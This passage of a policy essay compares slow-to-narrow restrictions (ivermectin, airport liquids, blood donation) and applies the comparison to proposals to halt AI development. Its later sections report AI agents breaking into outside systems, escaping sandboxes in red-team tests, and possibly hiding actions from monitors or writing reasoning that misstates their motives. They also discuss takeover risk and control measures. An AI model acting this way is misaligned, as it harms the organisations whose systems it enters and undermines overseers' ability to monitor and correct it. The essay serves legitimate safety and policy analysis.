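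Ivermectin campaigns elsewhere had meanwhile shown who was in danger. Every known case of brain damage was in a person with more than 30,000 larvae per millilitre of blood. A trained microscopist could count larvae on a slide, but not quickly enough to test a whole village. Kamgno and his colleagues used the LoaScope, a smartphone attached to a simple microscope. It automatically counted the larvae in a drop of blood in two to three minutes, and operators needed only an hour's training.

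Between August and October 2015 the team tested 16,259 people in the six untreated areas.

| Outcome | People | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Received ivermectin | 15,522 | 95.5% |
| Excluded because of a high larva count | 340 | 2.1% |
| Excluded for pregnancy, breastfeeding, illness or drunkenness | 397 | 2.4% |

None of the 15,522 people treated had a severe reaction. At the 1999 rates, treating everyone would have caused about 62 severe neurological reactions and eight deaths. The old policy had therefore withheld the drug from about 260 people for each severe reaction it prevented. With the test, the drug was withheld from only five or six people per reaction prevented. The sample was large enough to put the 95% upper bound on the risk at about one in 5,200, compared with the 1999 rate of one in 260.

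At first the team excluded people with more than 26,000 larvae per millilitre, which left a margin below the known danger level. After two weeks, a patient with a count of 24,599 had bleeding in the eye. This was not a severe reaction, but it was a possible warning, so the team lowered the limit to 20,000 and continued the trial.

*Modelling Neglected Tropical Diseases diagnostics* warns that people who go untreated under this approach may keep river blindness in circulation. Kamgno and his colleagues answer that only 0.7% of the people they examined were both excluded for high counts and possibly infected with river blindness, and that doctors could give these people a different drug. The 29% of eligible residents who did not take part leave a larger gap. Many of them probably stayed away because they remembered 1999.

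The approach that succeeded in one district has also not yet become general policy. *An Integrated District Mapping Strategy for Loiasis to Enable Safe Mass Treatment*, a study in Gabon, notes that the World Health Organization still recommends no strategy for eliminating river blindness in countries with *Loa loa*. About 42 million people live in areas with a substantial risk of *Loa loa* infection, according to *From the Laboratory to the Field*.

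### Liquids at airports

On 10 August 2006 the British government announced that it had uncovered a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with explosives hidden in soft drink bottles. That morning, passengers could take little more than a wallet into the cabin. Calder (2026), in *Airport security rules*, recalls that pens were also banned on transatlantic flights because ink is a liquid.

Governments narrowed the ban on liquids in cabin baggage after three months. Passengers could carry containers of up to 100 millilitres if they all fitted in a one-litre plastic bag. This rule used volume to identify a safer group of containers, so screeners did not need to find out what was in them. The European Commission's *Liquids, aerosols and gels* describes the remaining ban as temporary, to last until suitable screening technology became readily available. Governments also set dates for meeting this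 exit condition.

| Planned change | What happened |
|---|---|
| EU, April 2011: screen some liquids bought outside the EU instead of banning them | Dropped, because few airports could do the screening |
| EU, April 2013: screen all liquids | Replaced with a gradual plan |
| EU, about January 2016: end the restrictions | Not achieved |
| UK, December 2022: new scanners at most major airports | Postponed to June 2024 after the pandemic |
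| UK, June 2024: new scanners at most major airports | Several airports got extensions, and within days the government restored the limit at those that had relaxed it |

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 245/2013* (2013) explains why the first two dates for lifting the limits on carry-on liquids failed. Agence Europe's *Transition towards authorised on-board liquids* (2013) reports the expectation that the limits would be gone by about 2016. According to Business Traveller's *EU postpones lifting of carry on liquids restrictions* (2012), when the Commission gave up the 2013 date, it said the threat was still significant but identified the scale of the change as the main problem. Trials had shown that screening every passenger's liquids would be hard to carry out.

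Computed tomography scanners, which use the same technology as hospital CT machines, then provided a better test. They build a three-dimensional image of a bag and can detect explosives in liquids. European officials approved some of them to screen containers of any size, but in 2024 new technical information showed that the approved machines needed improvement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) restored the 100-millilitre limit from 1 September, "as a precautionary measure", until laboratories confirmed that revised versions met the standard. Britain had already done the same in June. Calder's sources said the scanners had mistaken sunscreen for a dangerous substance, and the industry also worried that they might pass dangerous items as safe.

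ACI Europe, the association of European airports, objected in *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* that regulators had set no timeline or process for lifting the new restriction. The 2024 regulation does specify what finding would end the restriction, which many restrictions don't, but it sets no deadline for reporting progress. The earlier rules did set deadlines, but airports had no means of meeting them.

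Since summer 2025, each British airport has been able to drop the 100-millilitre limit on liquids once it satisfies government inspectors. According to The National's *Heathrow lifts 100ml liquid limit and lets passengers keep laptops in bags* (2026), Heathrow finished doing so in January 2026 after spending £1 billion on scanners. It now allows containers of up to two litres. Early in 2026, Manchester, Stansted and Cardiff had the new scanners but still applied the old limit. Corry's *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (2026) reports that Shannon, in Ireland, ended its limit on 7 September 2026, using upgraded versions of scanners installed in 2021. The United States still limits containers to 3.4 ounces, about 100 millilitres. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reports that officials are considering an exception for water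 carried by passengers they have vetted in advance.

Some of the delay was justified, though twenty years is a long time for a temporary measure. If regulators had kept to the 2024 deadline, they would have relied on machines that performed less well than they believed. The restriction is also mild. Calder estimates that half a million people an hour pass through airport security worldwide. If the rule takes each of them an extra minute, it takes about 8,300 years of people's time annually. The loss of an airliner with 300 people on board, each with 40 years left to live, would take 12,000 years of life. So even if a minute in a queue were as bad as a minute of lost life, the rule would be worthwhile if it prevented one such loss about every 17 months. Since queuing is much less bad than dying, preventing one every few decades could be enough.

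### Blood from gay and bisexual men

Before anyone could test blood for HIV, about half of Americans with haemophilia caught the virus from clotting products made from donated blood. In 1985 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977. HIV was much more common among these men, the new antibody test missed recent infections, and being turned away as a donor does much less harm than catching HIV from a transfusion.

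By about 1999, laboratories could test blood for HIV's genetic material, which cut the period when a new infection escapes detection to around ten days. A man who had not had sex for a year would be well past that period. A one-year wait would therefore have identified a much safer group of donors, but the FDA kept its lifetime ban on men who had had sex with men until December 2015.

Supporters of the ban pointed out that laboratories make mistakes, and that another unknown virus might spread before any test existed. The second argument deserves some weight, because HIV had spread that way. But the FDA did not apply the same caution to everyone. A woman who had slept with a man she knew had HIV had to wait only a year to donate, while a man who had slept with another man once in 1978 could never donate. The European Commission's consistency requirement would have ruled this out.

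In 2010 a federal advisory committee called the ban suboptimal because it let in some high-risk donors and kept out some low-risk ones, but voted nine to six to keep it and asked for more research. Some relevant evidence already existed in Australia, where states had changed to a one-year wait at different times between 1996 and 2000. Seed and colleagues (*Transfusion*, 2010) found no significant rise in HIV among donors afterwards. The FDA relied on Australia's experience when it adopted a one-year wait in 2015.

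In April 2020 the pandemic caused a shortage of blood, and the FDA reduced the wait to three months. The tests were much the same as before, but turning donors away now did more harm. Britain began assessing donors individually in 2021, Canada followed in 2022, and the FDA did the same in May 2023. American blood banks now ask every donor the same questions. Anyone who has had anal sex in the past three months, and has had a new partner or more than one partner in that time, has to wait three months. Drugs that prevent HIV can make a new infection harder to detect, so people who take them also have to wait.

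This sorting is still crude because it turns away many uninfected people and depends on honest answers. But it is based on behaviour that transmits the virus and that a donor can change. Italy had assessed donors individually since 2001, so American officials could have studied a working example for 22 years before they adopted the idea.

### Why narrowing comes late

| Restriction | Time until sorting replaced it |
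|---|---|
| No flights through any ash over Europe | 5 days |
| No ivermectin in six areas of Okola | 16 years |
| Cabin liquids at British airports | 19 years, at the first airports to gain approval |
| No blood from gay and bisexual men in the United States | 38 years |

Some of the delay came from waiting for technology. The LoaScope did not exist in 1999, and the scanners of 2006 could not do what today's can. But missing technology doesn't explain why the lifetime ban on blood donation lasted 16 years after genetic tests came in, or why nobody set an ash limit before 2010.

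One cause of delay is that a restriction stops people from collecting data about what it forbids. Blood banks knew how common HIV was among gay and bisexual men in general, but not among those who would volunteer to donate and pass the screening questions, because those men weren't allowed to. People who want to end such a restriction can't produce the evidence that its supporters correctly say is missing.

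The remedy is to lift the restriction for a few cases and watch them closely. Kamgno's team treated people village by village, sent doctors back on four of the next six days and lowered its limit at the first warning. When places change their rules at different times, as the Australian states did, researchers can compare them without running a trial.

Small trials often miss rare harms, and they can mislead if the cases released are safer than the rest. If one released case could spread the danger everywhere, the authorities may be able to test the sorting method on samples in a sealed laboratory, but not the effects of release.

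Blame also delays the move to a narrower restriction. When an official lets through a dangerous case, the victims can be identified and can sue. In 1992 a French court sentenced the former head of the national blood transfusion centre to four years in prison over contaminated clotting products. Turning away a safe donor carries no comparable risk for the official, because nobody can say which patient would have received that blood. Officials who want to protect themselves will therefore restrict too much, even if they are honest about the evidence.

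Suppose officials feel all the harm from a miss but only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm. In the 1,000-case example, sorting becomes the better policy once the loss from restricting a safe case exceeds about 5.6 units, but these officials will not switch to it until that loss exceeds about 56.

The exception is when the safe cases belong to someone powerful. Airlines knew how much they were losing each day under the ash restrictions, and their chief executives could telephone ministers. Villagers in Okola and men who wanted to give blood had far less influence. That probably explains part of why the ash restrictions lasted five days and the restrictions on blood donation lasted 38 years. If so, the time a restriction took to end is not good evidence of when it became safe to end it.

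Independent review can help by giving the decision to people who did not impose the restriction and who have to count both kinds of error. But reviewers can also be blamed for a missed danger. In 2010, an outside American committee criticised the blood ban and then voted to keep it. Reviewers also depend on data that the restriction may have prevented anyone from collecting, so review works better after a trial than as a substitute for one.

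Finally, people and institutions adapt to a rule, which can make it harder to narrow. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet" in which the American government expanded in each great crisis of the 20th century and shrank afterwards, but never to its old size. New agencies acquire staff and budgets, businesses adjust to the new rules, and the public gets used to them. Court rulings made in an emergency also remain available to later governments. Justice Jackson warned in his *Korematsu* dissent that the principle behind the decision "lies about like a loaded weapon".

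Airports show how this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In 2012 British airports lobbied to keep the liquids ban beyond 2013, although their customers disliked it. The Airport Operators Association said it wanted the ban to end, but only once the technology had matured (*AOA welcomes decision by the European Commission*, 2012). Its three tests for partly lifting the ban were whether the change would benefit passengers, improve security and be practical for airports (Travel Weekly, 2012). By then airports had built their checkpoints and trained their staff around the ban, so changing it was expensive and risky for them even if the new rule would be better.

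Higgs's ratchet is only a tendency. American airports made passengers take off their shoes from 2006, after a man tried to blow up an aircraft with a shoe bomb in 2001. That requirement ended in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *US Airport Security* (2026). The ratchet also explains the blood ban poorly, since few people gained from the ban. Blame and missing data better explain why it was slow to change.

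Expiry dates are meant to counter the ratchet by making those who want to keep a restriction argue for it again. None of the deadlines in Europe or Britain ended the limit on liquids on time, because setting a date did not make airports ready or scanners reliable. If the limit had lapsed automatically, passengers would have depended on whatever screening was in place that day. For a catastrophic danger, it is safer for the date to trigger a published review, requiring the authorities to report what they have learned, how many safe cases they have restricted and why a narrower rule would still be worse. Even a required review can become a formality. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

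## Does the argument support halting AI work across the board?

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone want governments to stop all large-scale AI development, including projects that would have been harmless. Their case relies on the same four claims as the case for wearing gloves with every patient: some future AI systems will be dangerous, one of them could do enormous harm, nobody can tell in advance which, and stopping the safe ones does comparatively little harm. Critics dispute all four. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paused part of their work after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' systems without permission. Those pauses are a small-scale test of parts of the argument.

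### Why some people want to stop now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He argued that the important thresholds may not be obvious, that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen when, and that a laboratory might cross a threshold without noticing. He wanted all large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, to stop worldwide and indefinitely.

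Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expected the first failure with such a system to kill everyone. In his view, governments would have to cap the computing power used in training and keep lowering the cap as methods improved. They would also have to track every advanced chip sold and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

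He considered an exception for AIs that only solve problems in biology, were not trained on text from the internet and cannot plan. These AIs can be identified as a safer subgroup because of how the danger arises, just as the Army could have known that babies were not saboteurs. But he would drop the exception if it complicated the rule at all. That makes sense if one wrongly exempted system could kill everyone, but it also means giving up some medical research that he thought was probably safe.

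Later versions are more detailed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone who owns more than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024. MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty the same year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 of those chips would take about five years to reach the training limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods but let people keep using existing AI. The team thought the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately,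 but warned that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

The main alternative to halting now is to keep building and test each model for dangerous abilities, stopping when a test finds one. People who want to stop now say that this only delays the pause until the danger is close. The plan works if developers can recognise when they are close to building a dangerous model, can stop before they build it, and still have the power to stop at that point. By then the companies will be richer and more of the economy will depend on their products. Stopping also takes time. If the computing power used in training doubles every six months and a treaty takes two years to negotiate, developers will be using 16 times as much when the treaty comes into force as when talks began.

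There is a good case that safety tests for AI are unproven. Validating a sufficiently sensitive test would take hundreds of known dangerous cases, and nobody has a single confirmed example of an AI that could kill everyone. A capable system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Tests can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test, before any decision about releasing a model.

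But a weak test doesn't show how common the danger is, so p remains unknown, and a halt is justified only if p is large enough to outweigh the harm the halt would do. The argument about the brink also gives no way to decide when to stop. If nobody can see where the brink is, the same reasoning would have supported stopping in 2019, when the best language models could barely write a coherent page. Developers have trained many far larger models since Yudkowsky's article without a catastrophe. That is only weak evidence of safety, because 30 harmless models leave a 95% upper bound of nearly 10% on the risk from each, and the next models will be more capable than these.

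### Computing power as a proxy

Halting AI work requires defining what must stop. A general-purpose model has no single use to regulate, so lawmakers have regulated models by the computing power used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can argue that a model above this threshold is not dangerous, and the European Commission can add models below it on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

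| Model | Approximate training operations | Above the EU's line? | Above MIRI's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

(OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama. DeepSeek's follows from the size of the model and of its training data. GPT-4's is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, a research group.)

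None of these models could have killed everyone, so for Yudkowsky's purposes every "yes" in the table is a false alarm. Under EU law, a false alarm means the developer must do some extra testing and paperwork, while under MIRI's treaty the model would never have been built. The same proxy can therefore be good enough for deciding whom to inspect but much too crude for deciding what to ban, unless missing a dangerous model would be so bad that almost any number of false alarms is acceptable.

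The line also misses some capable models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best models of its time while using well under 10²⁵ operations. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need only 10²⁴ in a little over two years. The paper's range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so this tenfold drop could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. A fixed line therefore catches a smaller share of dangerous models each year, which is why Yudkowsky wants a falling cap and MIRI wants to restrict research as well.

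A model can also become more capable after training, for example by spending longer on each problem or getting new tools. Specialised models may be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

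The great advantage of computing power over tests of the finished model is that officials can apply the rule before the danger exists, since a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The necessary chips are also hard to make and easy to count. Computing power is a good guide to which systems officials should examine first, but it doesn't reliably predict what a system will do once someone connects it to the internet.

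### The case against a general halt

Critics argue that a halt would delay advances that could save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. In a world of eight billion people, that is as bad as an extra 0.075% chance of extinction, counting only people alive now. A 20-year halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to offset those deaths, or by 15 points if AI would prevent nearly all deaths, as some people hope. A halt can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should reject it in both cases, while someone who puts the risk at 50% may accept it in either. Counting future generations would favour a halt, provided that it only delays the benefits of AI rather than losing them permanently.

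The next objection is that rivals may not stop. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival has a 20% chance. If only the careful developer stops, the rival builds the technology first and the risk doubles. A worldwide halt removes the risk as long as it holds, but if the rival secretly carries on, the risk is again 20%. The halt is therefore safer than letting the careful developer proceed only if it has more than a 50% chance of holding. If the rival is just as careful, a failed halt does not add to the risk, so the objection depends on how much less careful the rivals are. Most proponents of a halt accept that it would not be enough for one country or company to stop alone, which is why they ask for a treaty.

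Governments show little sign of wanting a halt. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown by then, so some of the resistance comes from outside the industry.

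Enforcement would be hard even if governments were willing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites studies finding that officials can detect and measure computing power, that monitoring chips can verify limits on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell training a model from running one. Safety research is much harder to tell from research that makes models more capable, since some work does both. A ban on better training methods would be harder still to enforce, because researchers can work on them with small computers or on paper.

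To work, a halt would need an authority able to inspect every large data centre in the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies to restrict AI to a few organisations concentrate power and leave society depending on a few points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. A government that ran the inspections would also be the only one able to run a secret project of its own. Supporters of a halt answer that a race to build superintelligence would also concentrate power, in whichever company or country won it. They are right, but a treaty with weak safeguards could let the inspecting government win that race.

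Finally, critics doubt that people would learn enough during a pause. In the earlier example of a technology with a 10% chance of being dangerous, waiting was better than permitting it only if the chance of learning whether it was dangerous exceeded about 11%. Nobody can directly study a superhuman system before it exists, and people have usually learned to make machines safe by building them and watching them fail. Economists have results on both sides. Gan mentions a model in which learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and another, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in which faster progress can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. In a third, by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about the risks over time and should adopt the technology gradually.

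Proponents reply that researchers understand existing models poorly and could study them for years, and that governments need the time to build inspectorates. This is plausible, but it leaves open what finding would end the halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. Those conditions would end the ban, but nobody has defined how broad the consensus must be, and experts on AI risk have disagreed for decades. Such a ban could easily become permanent, in which case its defenders should weigh it against losing the benefits permanently rather than delaying them.

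### Dividing computing power instead of stopping

A regulator could choose a middle course between a halt and full speed by making developers spend more of their computing power on safety. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how to do this when nobody knows how effective safety research is. Gan models a single company that, at full speed, spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. In the model, AI then takes 18 months to go from being able to automate coding to outperforming top experts, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control along the way.

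That 75% is a judgement borrowed from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%. The danger per month is

(h + k × speed) × e⁻ˢ

where h is the danger of having a system at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each step up to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where H is the total danger over the whole period. Enough knowledge to halve the danger throughout would cut a 75% chance of catastrophe to 50%. Slower research leaves more time for S to grow before each step, but also exposes people to h for longer.

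The regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. The second limit represents the risk that a rival could catch up.

Gan lists 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In some, it is much less productive than in the baseline. In others, its lessons partly stop applying to stronger models, or the danger continues after the 18 months. In three, safety work also makes AI more capable. The regulator must choose fixed shares before knowing which possibility is true. Gan compares 11,804 combinations of shares and picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under a combination than under the best fixed shares for the same possibility.

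The answer depends on whether customers could immediately use the computing power that research no longer needs once the 18 months are over.

| | Customers can use it | Customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 41% |
| Safety research | 14.5% | 14% |
| Customers | 35.5% | 45% |
| Longest delay to a milestone | None | 1.1 months |
| Largest regret | 5.9 points | 4.9 points |
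| Chance of catastrophe, baseline | 58% | 55% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the full danger continues afterwards | 99% | 99% |

In the ten possibilities where safety work does not improve capability, the chosen shares come within 0.15 points of the best ones. So not knowing how productive safety research is matters very little to the choice, at least among the fixed shares Gan tries. Nearly all the regret comes from not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability. In the first column, finding that out would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero. Being able to tell safety work from capability work would also be valuable for a halt, since most proponents want safety research to continue.

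A regulator that knows the technology and can change how computing power is divided over time does better to devote a large share to safety early. The best plan that leaves capability research at 50% starts with over a third of computing power on safety. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Taking six times as much computing power from customers could bring the 75% down to between 14.5% and 21%, with delays of about three to five months. When a company already uses more than 64% of its computing power for research, the better choice in the model is to take the extra computing power for safety from capability research, which slows that research down. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, though that figure includes free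 users and some safety work.

None of these results shows that slowing down is better than halting, because every plan in the model has to reach the final level of capability, no more than a year late. Suppose a permanent halt would leave the world as it is, with no danger or further benefits from AI. At a 51% chance of catastrophe, carrying on is better only if the gain from a good outcome is slightly larger than the loss from a catastrophe. At 14%, the gain needs to be only about a sixth of the loss. Whether to proceed at all therefore depends on the judgement about risk, which is borrowed from outside the model and can't be tested with it.

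Gan also assumes that pausing works. The model's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If people learned nothing from safety research, moving computing power to it from capability research would increase the danger by exposing them to each dangerous level for longer, as the critics' point about learning implies. The exception is a complete pause, which lets unused computing power build up. Progress is then faster afterwards, so less time is spent at each dangerous level, which can reduce the risk even if nobody learns anything. Many critics of pauses instead expect a sudden jump in capability to increase the risk by leaving less time to notice problems.

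Enforcing such a rule would require records that companies do not yet keep. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety relies on rough labels for a single week. Six AI and chip companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, to monitor their models and bring in independent auditors. But Gan points out that the accord does not set a share of computing power for safety.

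### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

The agents that escaped in July compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it responded by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The precaution was broad, since most of those tasks were presumably harmless. OpenAI chose which tasks to stop based on what the models could reach, not on how much computing power had gone into training them. Reach was a better proxy for danger in this case, because a model with no route out of its environment can't break into another company.

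OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. Some work restarted under the new controls, and some needed further changes. The company moved safety research to the new, more isolated environments first. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra, an unreleased model that might have been capable of very serious cyberattacks, had still not resumed.

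Within this broader stop, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI continued work it considered less dangerous, and wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

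The company said the new security had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total but estimated that the added monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a sign that containing AI agents will keep getting more expensive. This computing power is a continuing cost of narrowing the restriction, much like the cost t of testing each case in the earlier formulas, and may well cost less than keeping the work stopped.

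It is less clear whether the monitoring is good enough. It checks a model's actions, its internal activity and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this written reasoning does not always reflect the real reasons for a model's actions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. OpenAI has not published how many dangerous actions the monitoring misses.

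OpenAI adopted a sensible rule for doubtful cases. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. They do not have to prove harm first. An agent could still act for about an hour before the pause, which is a long time for software.

Outsiders had little way to judge any of this at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the federal government's review of new models was voluntary and its details were unpublished. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

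### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios notes that they did not technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

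This was a narrower restriction than OpenAI's. If the accident came from a mistake in how staff set up the tests, it was reasonable to stop those tests until someone had fixed the mistake, and stopping unrelated work would have added little. But a narrow pause relies on the company to identify the cause correctly, and the same company bears the cost of a wider stop. Gan notes that Anthropic reported in its filing to sell shares that it has also delayed some releases and limited access to others so that safety measures could keep up. This disclosure gives investors some warning that pauses may recur, but it does not commit Anthropic to making them.

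### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Hours later it said it had paused training its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again. The agencies involved said they had found either no access to non-public information or no effect on their systems. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Los Angeles Times reported it.

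OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different incident. In September, a configuration error had given one of its research models limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed on 1 October with internet access barred (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

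The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, so it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit that count. If the wider halt began only on 25 September, as the first reports suggest, it lasted six days. None of these reports gives a figure for the pause's cost.

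OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. In some cases they succeeded, by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported those in other people's software to its makers. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do it with some effort.

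On 22 October two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The next day OpenAI announced that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The reports mention no independent confirmation that it had met its own condition for resuming.

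### From one company to every company

The two OpenAI pauses show that a large developer can stop a broad class of work within days and then clear parts of it. During the September pause, the company also learned something useful in less than two weeks, which contradicts any claim that developers learn nothing from pauses. It did so by running AI agents in a controlled setting. A ban on training larger models would have allowed this exercise, but a ban on running such agents would have prevented it. People designing a general halt therefore need to decide which uses of AI it will allow.

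OpenAI learned how to contain its models better. Better containment reduces the damage a dangerous model can do, as treatment does for a disease, but it doesn't show which models are dangerous. Yudkowsky worries about systems clever enough to defeat any containment people can build, and tests with today's agents can't show whether such systems are near. If anything, his worry is somewhat supported by the fact that agents found previously unknown flaws in their own restricted environments.

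The losses from a pause don't grow in simple proportion to its length either. A developer that stops for 11 days keeps its staff, its chips and most of its lead, and can still sell its existing models. If it stops for several years, its researchers may move to a country outside the agreement, and investors may stop paying for chips that nobody can use. The pauses also never tested whether rivals would stop. If a rival needs about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project assumes, OpenAI could pause for 11 days without much fear of being overtaken. A halt lasting decades would require rivals to stop too, and each would need a way to check that the others had.

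OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to start again. This may be tolerable for a pause of a few days, since the company knows its own systems best and a slow outside review could discourage it from pausing at all. In a general halt, every developer and government would have a reason to declare its own work safe first. Inspectors would have to verify repairs before work resumed, and by late October METR and Redwood had not verified them even at one company that was cooperating.
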